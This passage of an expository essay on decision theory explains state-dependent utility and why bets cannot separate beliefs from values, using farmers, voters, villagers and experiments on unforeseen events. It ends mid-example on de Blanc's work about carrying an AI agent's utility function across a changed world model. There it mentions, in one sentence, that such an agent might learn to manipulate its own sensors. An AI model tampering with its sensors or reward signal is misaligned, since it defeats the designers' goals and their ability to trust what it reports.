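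The agent envies the producer, so money is worth more to him when she earns less. A payment of *w* dollars gives him √*w* units of utility if demand is high, 1.5√*w* if it is moderate and 2.5√*w* if it is low. His bets satisfy the usual axioms and don't reveal the envy. The producer assumes that his utility is √*w* in every state and infers from his bets that he assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to high, moderate and low demand.

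She decides to pay him the same amount if demand is high or moderate and nothing if it is low. She calculates that $16 is just enough to make the wide campaign worth his while.

| | Wide campaign at $16 | Narrow campaign at $16 |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's calculation | 4 − 3 = 1 | ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| The agent's actual utility | ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 − 3 = 2 | ⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × 6 − 1 = 2.33 |

She expects to make 150 − 16 = $134 on average. But the agent runs the narrow campaign, and she makes only about $99. If she had asked for the narrow campaign and paid a flat $1, she would have made $109. If she had known his true utilities, she could have offered a little over $23 and made about $127 from the wide campaign.

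The producer's description correctly ranks any two payment schemes for the same campaign. Before subtracting effort, the agent's true expected utility is always 5/3 of the producer's figure for the narrow campaign and 5/4 of the producer's figure for the wide one. Because these ratios differ, the producer is comparing numbers in different units when she compares the campaigns.

The example does not depend on the producer knowing the effort costs in the same units as the agent. If she instead inferred them from the lowest flat fee he would accept for each campaign if she could watch him work, she would put them at 0.6 and 2.4 and offer only about $13, which is even less adequate.

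In Grant and Karni's other version, envy makes the agent happier when demand is lower but does not affect what money is worth to him. It adds 1 unit to his utility if demand is moderate and 2 if it is low. His bets now reveal his true probabilities. The producer offers him $36 if demand is high or moderate and expects to make $114, but he prefers the narrow campaign, 4 units to 3.5, and she makes $86. Since the agent can affect demand, she needs to know his level constants as well as his beliefs.

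These examples have convenient numbers. A producer who used the same contract for many concerts would discover the problem, because low demand, which can occur only after a narrow campaign, would occur a third of the time. But she would not know whether the cause was the agent's beliefs, his envy or his dislike of effort, and each would require a different contract.

### Bias or stakes

Researchers who study motivated beliefs want to know whether people think an event is more likely because they want it to happen. Tsakas's example of voters who might emigrate if their side lost shows how hard this is to measure with bets.

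Suppose that the supporters of both candidates think that the race is even. If a dollar would be worth 20 per cent less to supporters of the losing side, their bets imply

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

Each side then seems to give its own candidate a 56 per cent chance, and the researcher reports a gap of 11 percentage points between people with identical beliefs.

The error can also hide a real bias. Tsakas suggests that some disappointed voters might console themselves by spending, which would make money worth more to them after a defeat. Suppose a voter gives her candidate a 55 per cent chance in an even race, and a dollar would be worth 20 per cent more to her if he lost. Her bets imply a chance of 50.5 per cent, so she seems almost unbiased. A researcher who uses such figures to estimate how overconfidence affects voter turnout will carry the error into that estimate.

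The researcher can't treat state-independence as a harmless convention here. Assuming that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins means assuming that the entire gap is bias, when the study was meant to find out whether it is.

### When the rival pairs disagree

Rival pairs of probabilities and utilities imply the same choices as long as both parts of a pair come from the same person and we use them together. They can imply different choices when someone else uses one part without the other, or when somebody other than the agent sets the odds.

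Tsakas says that we need the actual belief of the paralysed man's wife to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Suppose that a trip would be worth $3,000 to her if her husband recovered and nothing if he didn't, and that she must pay in advance. One earlier description of her gives him a 0.9 chance of recovery and makes a dollar worth the same to her in both cases. Another gives him a 0.1 chance and makes a dollar worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Under either, she will pay up to $2,700. So an observer needs her actual belief only if he takes the value of the trip from somewhere else, such as other families' reports of how much happier their holidays made them.

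If the hospital publishes a success rate of 80 per cent and the downhearted husband adopts it as his own probability, he will pay up to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 cents, for a ticket that pays a dollar if his wife lives, because a dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. An observer who thinks that he values money equally in both cases predicts 80 cents. Ordinary evidence would multiply his odds, but the published figure replaces them with 4 to 1, which is a bigger change from even odds than from the 2 to 1 that the observer thinks he started with.

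This affects policy. Tsakas describes research that combines women's reported chances of becoming pregnant with their choices of contraceptive to estimate how much they want to avoid pregnancy and predict how they would respond to a new policy. Suppose that paying women for accurate forecasts leads them to report, for every method, twice the chance of failure they actually believe. The researcher will conclude that they mind pregnancy only about half as much as they do, and will underestimate how many would switch to a method with a lower published failure rate.

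Baccelli notes that many results in economics assume that different people share the same beliefs. Choices alone cannot show whether they do. In the earlier example, the farmer bets as though rain had a probability of 0.9, and his neighbour as though it had a probability of 0.1. They agree that the neighbour will pay the farmer $100 if it rains, and the farmer will pay him $100 if it doesn't. If money is worth the same to each of them in any weather, they disagree about the forecast, and each expects to profit at the other's expense. If instead both think that rain has an even chance, each is moving money to the weather in which he needs it more, and both are better off. A regulator who wanted to allow insurance but discourage gambling would need to know which is true, but the farmers' choices are the same in either case.

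### What representation theorems describe

Philosophers disagree about whether theorems like Savage's describe anything in a person's mind. One might think that if someone chooses as though he had certain probabilities and utilities, then he has them. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that the inference is too quick, even if we ignore state-dependent utility. He replaced each probability *p* with a degree of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and changed the rule for evaluating acts to match. The value of an act is now the sum over states of

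*b*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*))

This equals nine times the act's expected utility. Savage's cook gave the egg a 0.8 probability of being good, so the degrees of belief are 8.2 that it is good and 2.8 that it is bad. The three acts have values of 72, 77.4 and 57.6, compared with expected utilities of 8.0, 8.6 and 6.4. Both rank the acts in the same order, so the cook's choices do not show even that his degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

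A forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. Suppose the husband thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and his desirabilities are 3 if she lives and 1 if she dies. Multiplying each probability by its desirability and rescaling gives a second probability function, with values of ¾ and ¼. The ratio of the second function to the first ranks the two propositions in the same order as his desirabilities. One can also mix the two functions, as Bolker's transformations do, until it is no longer clear which represents "beliefs" and which "values".

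These constructions are a problem for anyone who defines beliefs as whatever a theorem extracts from choices. Such a definition also assigns no beliefs to people who break the axioms, as most people sometimes do, or to someone who is indifferent between all acts, although he might know that it is raining. None of this shows that beliefs are unreal. Tsakas takes the actual belief to be a fact that observers cannot see directly, and defines the actual utility as the one that fits the person's choices when combined with that belief. He adds that readers who reject actual beliefs can keep his mathematics and treat the result as a definition.

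David Lewis took a position between these two. He thought we should attribute to someone the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of him as a whole, including the evidence he has seen. This would settle the surgeon's case. If half his patients have died, we should attribute to him a belief of one half and the grief a husband would ordinarily expect, because a belief of two thirds would mean he misjudges his own record.

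The supporter who bets too heavily on her candidate is a harder case. We can explain her bets by an unreasonable belief about the polls and ordinary attitudes to money, or by a reasonable belief and a strange attitude to money. If the rest of her life fits both descriptions equally well, Lewis's approach may not favour either, and perhaps neither is the true one. Baccelli and Tsakas would say that she still has one actual belief. That seems right if she can sincerely say how likely her candidate is to win, because her answer is evidence about her belief that does not come from her bets.

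## What a finer world model does to constant outcomes

Every method so far starts from a list of states and outcomes, and whoever writes the list decides how much detail to include. The outcome "she survives" covers both quick and slow recoveries, and "$100" covers that sum whatever bread costs. An agent's world model is the set of states and outcomes she distinguishes at a given time. A finer model splits some of them, which often explains why an outcome is worth more in one state than in another. One might hope that enough splitting would give an observer outcomes that are worth the same in every state.

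### A coarse outcome is an average

Suppose an outcome *x* comes in finer versions *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, each with a utility that does not vary with the state. Someone who receives *x* in state *s* does not know which version she will get, so its worth to her is an average weighted by their odds in that state:

*u*ₛ(*x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*, *s*)·*u*(*y*₁) + … + *P*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *s*)·*u*(*y*ₖ)

If the odds vary with the state, so does the worth of *x*, even though the agent's tastes are the same throughout.

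Suppose a villager thinks rain and drought are equally likely next season. Her well water is safe to drink with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.5 in a drought. A safe litre has utility 1 and an unsafe litre has utility 0, so a litre from the well has an expected utility of 0.9 in rain and 0.5 in a drought.

An observer who has not thought about safety offers her bets that pay in litres from the well. A litre if it rains is worth ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 to her, and a litre if there is a drought is worth ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The observer infers that she gives rain a probability of 0.45/0.70, or 0.643. If the bets instead pay in bottles that a laboratory has tested, each bet is worth ½, and the observer correctly infers 0.5.

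The figure of 0.643 is also the probability she would give to rain if she learned that the well was safe. A litre is worth having only if the water is safe, so a bet in well water works like a bet that the observer cancels if the water is bad. The observer has therefore measured her probability of rain given safe water, not her overall probability of rain. If the village installed a filter that gave the water a 90 per cent chance of being safe in any weather, the inferred probability would fall to 0.5 without any change in her opinion about the weather.

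Tested water gives the right answer only if a safe litre is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather, but she may well be thirstier in a drought.

| Worth of a safe litre in a drought, if it is worth 1 in rain | Probability of rain inferred from well water | Probability of rain inferred from tested water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, her greater thirst in a drought exactly makes up for the greater risk of bad water. An untested litre is then worth the same to her in both states, so only the coarser prize gives the right answer. In the last row both prizes give wrong answers, and the finer one has the larger error.

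### What splitting the states exposes

A finer model can also show state-dependent preferences that a coarser one hides. Suppose that in another village the water is safe with probability 0.7 whatever the weather, and that a bag of rice has utility 0.6 in every state. If the model distinguishes only rain from drought, a litre of water is worth 0.7 in both states, so a villager prefers it to the rice in both. If the model also distinguishes whether the well is safe, she prefers the litre in states where it is safe and the rice in states where it is not. This reversal, like the one with the fur coat and the shirt, violates Savage's third postulate.

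Yet the coarse model gave the right probability of rain in this village, because a litre was worth the same on average in wet and dry weather. In the first village, bets in well water satisfied every postulate and gave the wrong probability. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a model's probabilities are right by checking whether the agent satisfies the postulates within it.

Splitting the states also does not help if the prizes stay the same. Suppose the observer in the first village distinguishes safe wells from unsafe ones but still offers only well water as a prize. The villager will not care whether she wins a litre from an unsafe well, so the observer will conclude that she is certain the well is safe. He will still infer a probability of 0.643 for rain.

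### Savage's small worlds

Savage examined this problem in his 1954 book, seventeen years before Aumann wrote to him. He thought that, in principle, a person makes only one decision, how to live, with every possibility in view. He called the model for this decision the "grand world". In practice, people isolate a simpler problem, which he called a "small world", by ignoring some distinctions between states. If someone is interested only in the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of her small world, but it corresponds to 2,048 states of a world that describes whether each of the twelve eggs is rotten.

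Outcomes in a small world are coarser too. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The value of each option depends on uncertain events, though the simplest analysis treats all three as definite enjoyments. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. An outcome in a small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with results that depend on things the small world leaves out. Savage thought that a true outcome was an idealisation that "can perhaps never be well approximated".

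He then asked when a small world gives the same probabilities as the grand world. Let *P* be the grand-world probability, and let *h* and *g* be two small-world outcomes, with *h* the better. If the agent's choices in the small world satisfy the postulates, the only probability that fits her bets is

*Q*(*B*) = *E*(*h* − *g* | *B*)·*P*(*B*) / *E*(*h* − *g*)

Here *E* is an expected value in the grand world. The numerator is the part of the expected gain from having *h* instead of *g* that comes from cases where *B* happens, and the denominator is the whole expected gain. For the villager, *h* is a litre from the well and *g* is nothing, so the ratio is 0.45/0.70. For the husband in Aumann's example, *h* is $100 and *g* is nothing, so the ratio is 50/75, the two thirds that misled his wife.

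Savage showed with a mathematical example that *Q* and *P* can differ. The grand world is a square whose points have coordinates *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and the probability of any region is its area. The small world distinguishes only values of *x*, so each of its states is a vertical line. Its outcomes are nothing and various multiples of one prize, whose worth *h*(*x*, *y*) is positive and may vary over the square. We can think of *x* as next year's rainfall, *y* as the price of grain, and the prize as a share in a harvest. The small-world probability then has the density

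*q*(*x*) = ∫ *h*(*x*, *y*) d*y* / ∬ *h*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

with both variables running from 0 to 1. Savage left *h* general. If a share is worth *x* + *y*, the numerator is *x* + ½ and the denominator is 1, so the probability that *x* is below ½ is

*Q*(*x* < ½) = ∫ (*x* + ½) d*x*, from 0 to ½, = 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8

In the grand world, the probability of a wet year is 1/2. A share is worth 0.75 on average in the drier half of cases and 1.25 in the wetter half, so the agent would rather win one in a wet year, and the observer infers that she thinks a wet year is more likely. All the postulates hold, because two shares are better than one at every level of rainfall and changing the number of shares never changes which event she would rather bet on.

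A small world gives the right probability when the average difference in worth between two outcomes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Uncertainty about what a share is worth therefore does not cause the error by itself. If a share were worth ½ + *y*, its worth would still depend on the price of grain, but its average worth would be 1 at every level of rainfall, and *Q* would equal *P*.

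Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates and meets this condition a "microcosm", and one that satisfies the postulates but may not meet the condition a "pseudo-microcosm". He thought one could usually turn a small world into a pseudo-microcosm by enlarging it somewhat, but he saw no way to check the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He noted that it would hold automatically if just two of the outcomes were constant in the grand world. Two is also the number that Gaifman and Liu (2018) need in their simplified version of his system. But he admitted that using the idea of a grand-world outcome also means taking the grand world seriously.

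Savage was confident only about cases like a lottery, where the number on the winning ticket does not affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. He thought the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but he considered his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution". Aumann's example suggests that the risk is greater than Savage thought, at least for events that matter to people.

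Savage was surprised to find that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm are always right. A litre from the well has an average worth of 0.7 in the grand world, and multiplying this by the observer's mistaken probability of 0.643 gives 0.45, the true worth of the bet on rain. The observer can therefore predict the villager's bets in well water perfectly. He goes wrong only if he uses 0.643 for something else, such as deciding whether to build a reservoir.

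### Whether coarseness is to blame

Savage presented the discrepancy as a difference between a small world and the grand world, which suggests that a more detailed model would remove it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example of dollars and yen, instead attribute it to the choice of constant outcome, because the same ambiguity arises in the full model.

We can test their diagnosis on the square by varying the level of detail and the prize separately. In the full model, as in the small one, an observer can treat a harvest share as the constant outcome. He then has to explain the agent's bets with a probability density of *x* + *y* over the square, which again gives the region where *x* is below ½ a probability of 3/8.

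| Model | Probability that *x* < ½ if the prize is one unit of utility | Probability that *x* < ½ if the prize is a harvest share |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (rainfall and price) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Small world (rainfall only) | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The answer depends on the prize, not on the level of detail. This supports the three authors and shows what Savage assumed when he called 1/2 the right answer. He measured grand-world outcomes directly in units of utility and took for granted that a unit is worth the same at every point of the square. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether she values units equally everywhere and shares unequally, or values shares equally everywhere and units unequally.

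Savage's account is still more useful to somebody who has to pick a prize. It explains why a litre of well water varies in worth, and so why they should check other prizes for hidden features whose odds change with the event. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue that this search cannot show that the prize it ends with is constant in value. In *Small Worlds and State Dependent Utilities* (1992), they acknowledge that it is sometimes clear what to count as constant, and they hoped to find conditions under which an agent's preferences would determine a truly unique probability.

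### Deciding at any level of detail

Coarse outcomes can mislead the villager herself as well as the observer. Suppose she knows that her probability of rain is 0.5 and that a litre from the well is worth 0.7 on average. If she puts these into Savage's formula, a litre if it rains and a litre if there is a drought both come out at 0.35, so they seem equally good. In fact they are worth 0.45 and 0.25, respectively. Both of her inputs are correct, but she has treated an average over both kinds of weather as if it applied to each.

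Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory must avoid this. Savage's rule is sure to work only if the outcomes are so detailed that the agent's choice and the state together settle everything she cares about, and nobody makes decisions in that much detail. Jeffrey's averaging rule gives a proposition the same desirability however one divides it into finer versions, a property Joyce calls partition invariance. The villager can therefore group the cases as she likes. Dividing "I have a litre" by the weather gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7, and dividing it by safety gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999), a chapter of his book on causal decision theory, Joyce says Jeffrey's theory offers "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds" that does not need constant acts.

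It solves the villager's problem, because she never has to pretend that a litre is worth the same in both kinds of weather. The observer's problem remains, since a ranking of propositions usually doesn't determine the probability. But a finer model helps him somewhat here, unlike with bets.

Suppose the villager will have a litre from the well whatever happens, and ranks possible pieces of news. Relative to the average of 0.7, news of rain has desirability 0.2 and news of drought −0.2. By Bolker's theorem, the rival probabilities have the form *P*·(1 + *c*·*V*), where *V* is desirability and *c* is any number that keeps every probability positive. If she ranks nothing better than rain or worse than drought, *c* can be anywhere between −5 and 5, so the probability of rain can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

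Suppose she also ranks "the water is safe", with desirability 0.3, and "the water is unsafe", with −0.7. To keep these probabilities positive, *c* must lie between −10/3 and 10/7, and the probability of rain must lie between 1/6 and 9/14. The upper limit is 0.643 again, because the probability of unsafe water approaches zero as the probability of rain approaches that limit. The coarse propositions stay in the ranking when she adds finer ones, so a refinement cannot widen the range. It narrows the range when the new propositions have more extreme desirabilities than the old ones. Only unlimited desirabilities would shrink the range to a single value, and Joyce thinks rational agents have compelling reasons never to have them.

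He also objects that theories like Savage's get a unique probability only by assuming that any two events have a matching pair of prospects. The first prospect if the first event happens must be as desirable as the second prospect if the second event happens, and the two must also be equally desirable if their events do not happen. When one event is very good and the other very bad, there is often no plausible pair. A finer model makes such pairs harder to find, because the more an outcome's description includes, the fewer states it can occur in.

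### Whether any model is fine enough

An observer might account for the villager's thirst by splitting outcomes again, into "a safe litre when she is thirsty" and "a safe litre when she is not". But quenching her thirst may matter more to her if she has fields to work, and working them may matter more if the harvest will sell. Each refinement explains one way the previous prize's value to her varied, but the observer must still assume that the new prize's value does not vary.

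Bets cannot end this regress at any level of detail. Suppose a rival description of the villager gives rain a probability of 0.8 in the model with two states. Now split the states by safety, so that her real probabilities are 0.45 for rain with safe water, 0.05 for rain with unsafe water, and 0.25 for drought with each. We can extend the rival description to this finer model by multiplying both rain probabilities by 1.6 and both drought probabilities by 0.4, and dividing the utilities by the same numbers. A safe litre then has a utility of 0.625 in rain and 2.5 in a drought, and every bet keeps its expected utility. The same step works for any further split, so a finer model never eliminates a rival that fitted the bets in a coarser one. The ambiguity was there before the refinement, but refinement can make a reversal of preference visible, as with the litre and the rice, where a coarser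 model had averaged two opposite rankings into one.

If the regress ends in a model so detailed that each outcome describes everything the agent cares about, including the weather, then no outcome can occur in both kinds of weather, and none can serve as a unit of measurement. The same problem arose when the husband's prizes included his wife's survival.

Savage doubted that we could describe such a model. He considered taking the entire past, present and future of the universe as the world for every decision, but objected that the idea was vague and that making it precise would probably ruin its generality. He also called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in advance. Binmore (2017) cites this phrase as evidence that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theory,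 though Savage also argued that looking ahead at everything was the proper subject for a theory. If Binmore is right, the theory is usable only where its probabilities may be wrong, unless someone can confirm that the prizes are worth the same in every state.

A theory of decision does not escape the difficulty just by avoiding probability. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues this against supporters of conviction narrative theory, a psychological account on which people decide using stories they find convincing. He accuses them of a double standard for faulting probabilistic theories over grand-world problems that their own theory does not solve either.

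In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) gives up the idea that a small world should match a grand one. He regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct to judge probability and value. An expected utility analysis is then an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be good or bad. This view fits the lottery, the one case in which Savage felt secure, where the draw does not affect what the prizes are worth. In the villager's case the comparison is bad, because a drought affects what water is worth, while a roulette wheel does not affect what a chip is worth.

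On Shafer's view, an observer can stop refining when the comparison is good enough for his purpose. A prize whose worth varies by 10 per cent with the weather would be good enough for deciding whether to lend the villager an umbrella. But he has to estimate that 10 per cent from what he knows about villagers and droughts, because her bets would look the same if the variation were 80 per cent.

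## Whether beliefs or values changed with the world model

Refining a world model divides possibilities that the agent had already considered. People also discover possibilities they had never considered, and may then bet differently on the old ones. An observer who sees this would like to know whether the person's beliefs changed or her values did.

### A third kind of season

A woman farms land beside a river and has always assumed that every season is either rainy or dry. An observer offers her tickets that each pay a bag of rice in one kind of season. She values tickets on rain and drought equally, so each state has a decision weight of 0.5. Then a traveller tells her that rivers like hers sometimes flood, which had never occurred to her. The observer offers tickets again and finds weights of 0.3 for rain without a flood, 0.4 for drought and 0.3 for a flood. At least two descriptions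 fit her new choices.

| Description | Quantity | Rain | Drought | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs changed | Probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | Worth of a bag of rice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Values changed | Probability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| | Worth of a bag of rice | 6/7 | 8/7 | 1 |
| Either | Decision weight | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If her beliefs changed, she now thinks drought more likely than ordinary rain. A flood needs a wet season, so she may reasonably have taken more probability from rain than from drought to make room for it. If her values changed, she still thinks rain and drought equally likely, but she may have moved her fields uphill to avoid floods. The higher ground drains well in ordinary rain and dries out in a drought, so a bag of rice is now worth a third more to her in a drought.

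No choice among acts decides between the two, because they share the same decision weights. Her earlier choices don't settle the matter either, but they do tell the observer how much there is to explain. The weight of drought relative to rain has risen from 1 to 4/3, and

change in relative weight = change in odds × change in relative worth

If he knew one of the factors on the right, he could work out the other. For example, if he knew that a bag of rice had always been worth twice as much to her in a drought as in rain, he could conclude that she used to think rain twice as likely as drought and now thinks it one and a half times as likely. He needs to assume only that the relative worth of rice stayed the same over time, which is weaker than assuming that rice is worth the same in every state.

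Bayes' rule can give the change in odds after ordinary learning. If the farmer had heard a forecast that is 4/3 times as likely before a drought as before rain, the forecast would explain the whole change in her bets. But Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among states that already have some, and she had given floods no probability because she had never thought of them. A theory of discovery needs another rule, and each of the main theories derives one by assuming that something stays fixed.

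### Keeping the old odds

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, journal version 2013), Karni and Vierø assume that when an agent adds new states, the odds between the old ones do not change. The agent scales down the probabilities of all the old states in the same proportion. Bayes' rule instead removes states that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in an experimental study also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, explain the theory with an example from Chambers and Hayashi. A student choosing between two universities for her doctorate has thought of only two possible careers, a job at a research university and a job at a teaching college. A state specifies which career each university would lead to, so there are four states. When she realises that she might end up in the private sector, the four states become nine. Suppose she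 had given the old states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and now gives the five new ones a total of 0.5. The probabilities of the old states must then halve to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get.

Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms about choice. At each stage the agent satisfies axioms like those of Anscombe and Aumann, so each prize is worth the same in every state. Their axiom of "invariant risk preferences" requires her to rank lotteries the same way whichever acts she is considering, so discovering new acts doesn't change how she values the prizes. Consistency axioms then require her choices between acts that differ only in the old states to stay the same. These choices fix the ratios of the decision weights on the old states. Since the worth of the prizes hasn't changed, the ratios of the old probabilities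 must also stay the same.

The farmer used to be indifferent between a bag of rice if it rains and a bag if there is a drought, and now she prefers the second. This violates the consistency requirement, so the theory does not describe her. An observer who still insisted that she had kept the same odds would have to conclude that her values had changed.

The theory also cannot show that someone has kept her odds, even if she satisfies all its axioms. Suppose a neighbour who hears the same traveller ends up with weights of 0.35 for rain, 0.35 for drought and 0.3 for a flood. She still bets equally on rain and drought, as the theory requires. But her probabilities could be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if a bag of rice is now worth 7/6 to her in ordinary rain, 7/8 in a drought and 1 in a flood. Her beliefs and values would then both have changed without changing how she bets between rain and drought.

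Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed a discovery to make an old state null. They have in mind a discovery that falsifies something the agent used to think possible. Bets cannot confirm that this has happened, because a farmer who plans to move to the city if drought comes may lose all interest in bets that pay rice in a drought, even though he still thinks drought possible.

### Keeping the old utility

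David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's 2010 theory keeps utility fixed and lets probability depend on how someone lists the possible events. Each event has a number, which we can think of as its support, and its probability is its share of the total support of the events on the list. An event's support need not equal the sum of the supports of its parts. Dietrich compares this theory with his own in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2016).

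This fits the farmer if floods belong to what she used to call rain. Suppose "wet season" and "drought" each have a support of 4, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the traveller gets her to divide wet seasons into ordinary rain and floods, each with a support of 3, the total support becomes 10. The probabilities are then 0.3 for ordinary rain, 0.3 for floods and 0.4 for drought. She now gives wet seasons a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, only because she has listed them in more detail.

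Dietrich gives a similar example about two countries. Someone may think each country unlikely to attack the other, yet think war likely because he does not ask which would start it. People do reason this way, but the farmer's bets also fit a third description, in which her beliefs are consistent throughout.

| | Rain | Drought | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worth of a bag of rice | 1 | 1 | 3 |
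| Product | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The products are in the ratio 3 to 4 to 3, like the weights the observer found. On this description, the farmer still thinks that wet seasons and droughts are equally likely and that one wet season in four brings a flood. Rice is worth three times as much to her in a flood because she would lose her harvest. A psychologist who assumed that rice was always worth the same to her would report that she contradicts herself about the weather, when she has only realised that a flood would leave her hungry.

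Dietrich's own theory covers changes in both states and outcomes. A planner who is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on his island may fail to think of a tsunami, or may think of one without considering which direction it would come from. In each context the agent has his own list of states and outcomes, and his preferences satisfy six axioms modelled on Savage's. Dietrich proves that the agent then maximises expected utility in every context and revises his probabilities and utilities by three rules:

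- The probabilities of events that the change does not affect keep their ratios.
- The utilities of outcomes that the change does not affect keep their order and relative spacing.
- Some events, such as the results of coin tosses, keep the same probability however the agent describes the states.

Two of the axioms matter most for the farmer. The first extends the sure-thing principle across contexts. If two acts differ only in states that appear in both contexts, the agent must rank them the same way in both. The second is Savage's third postulate, which Dietrich imposes separately in every context. Together with Dietrich's version of the fourth postulate, it gives each outcome the same utility in every state within a context.

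The farmer violates the sure-thing axiom if "rain" means the same thing before and after the traveller's visit. If the old "rain" included floods, drought is the only state that appears in both contexts, and the axiom allows her probability for it to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Under the theory, the whole change would then be in her beliefs, because Dietrich also shows that utilities measured on the same scale stay the same when only the list of states changes.

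When outcomes change, utilities may need revising. Suppose someone thinks about food and drink in one context, drink and clothes in another, and clothes and food in a third. Better food matters as much to him as better drink in the first context, and better drink as much as better clothes in the second, but better clothes matter twice as much as better food in the third. No single utility function fits all three contexts, and Dietrich's rules allow this. But they never allow the worth of an outcome to depend on the state, so his observer cannot consider the possibility that the farmer moved her fields.

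### Whether people keep the old odds

Becker and colleagues tested the rule of constant odds in two experiments. In the first, 344 students saw 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. Without knowing these numbers, they estimated the share of each kind of ball. The experimenters then brought out a second urn they had not mentioned and drew a ball from it worth either 15 or 375 tokens. They poured the second urn into the first and asked for new estimates.

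The students reduced their estimates for the old prizes by between 7.5 and 13.6 percentage points on average, but the ratio of the two estimates hardly changed. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), a conference presentation of the work, reports that the ratio changed by no more than 0.04 on average in any of the four versions of the experiment. The true ratio of the two kinds of ball was about 0.67. The change in the estimated ratio was statistically significant in only one version, where 61 students moved it one way and 29 the other.

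Only about one student in five kept exactly the same ratio. The rest moved it a little, and in the other three versions roughly equal numbers moved it in each direction. The result is therefore better evidence that the odds stay constant for the average student than that they do for each student.

In the second experiment, 174 participants drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns and revised their estimates after each draw. Some of the urns held three or four colours. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between participants' estimates for the old colours did not change significantly in any of nine tests, after correction for the number of tests. Some participants changed nothing, perhaps because a button let them re-enter their last estimates.

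Participants also estimated how many marbles were of colours they had not yet seen. After a new colour appeared, their estimates for that colour and for the colours still unseen added up to more than their previous estimate for all unseen colours. Ahn and Ergin's theory allows this pattern, in which an event gains probability when someone divides it into parts. The same people were therefore inconsistent about unseen colours even though they kept the odds between known colours unchanged.

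Keeping the old odds was right in the first experiment, because adding new balls to an urn leaves the old ones in place. Other discoveries may change what was there before. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants eventually abandoned their old beliefs altogether when the experiment allowed for a change of regime. The farmer can't be sure which situation she is in, because the traveller did not tell her whether floods come on top of the seasons she knew or replace some of them.

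The experiments also cannot test the rule for someone like the farmer. Becker and colleagues used a method of Karni's that compares a reported probability with a random number, then offers a prize that depends either on a draw from the urn or on a lottery whose chance of winning is the random number. A token is presumably worth the same to a student whichever ball comes out, so the reports should reflect the student's beliefs. If the observer used the method on the farmer with rice as the prize, he would get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on every description. He would conclude that she had not kept her odds, even if she had.

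### Translating a stored utility function

Designers who write down an artificial agent's utility function don't have to infer its values from its choices, but they still have a problem when its world model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent built to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, where the agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain the atoms that its utility function refers to.

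If an agent's utility is defined in terms of its sensor reports, the same utility function still applies after its world model changes, because the possible reports stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because we want the agent to change the world outside it, and it might learn to manipulate its sensors instead. He proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one.

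In the models he considers, the agent is always in one of finitely many states that it cannot see directly. Each action moves it to another state with a certain probability, and each state produces sensor readings with a certain probability. His procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a map that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and a second map from the old states to the new.
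2. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. Starting from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction and for every action, and compare the sensor readings that the two models predict.
3. Adjust the two maps until the total error is as small as possible. De Blanc measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

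The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The third column shows the utilities given by the best maps his program found. The last column applies the same maps to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third of the four places.

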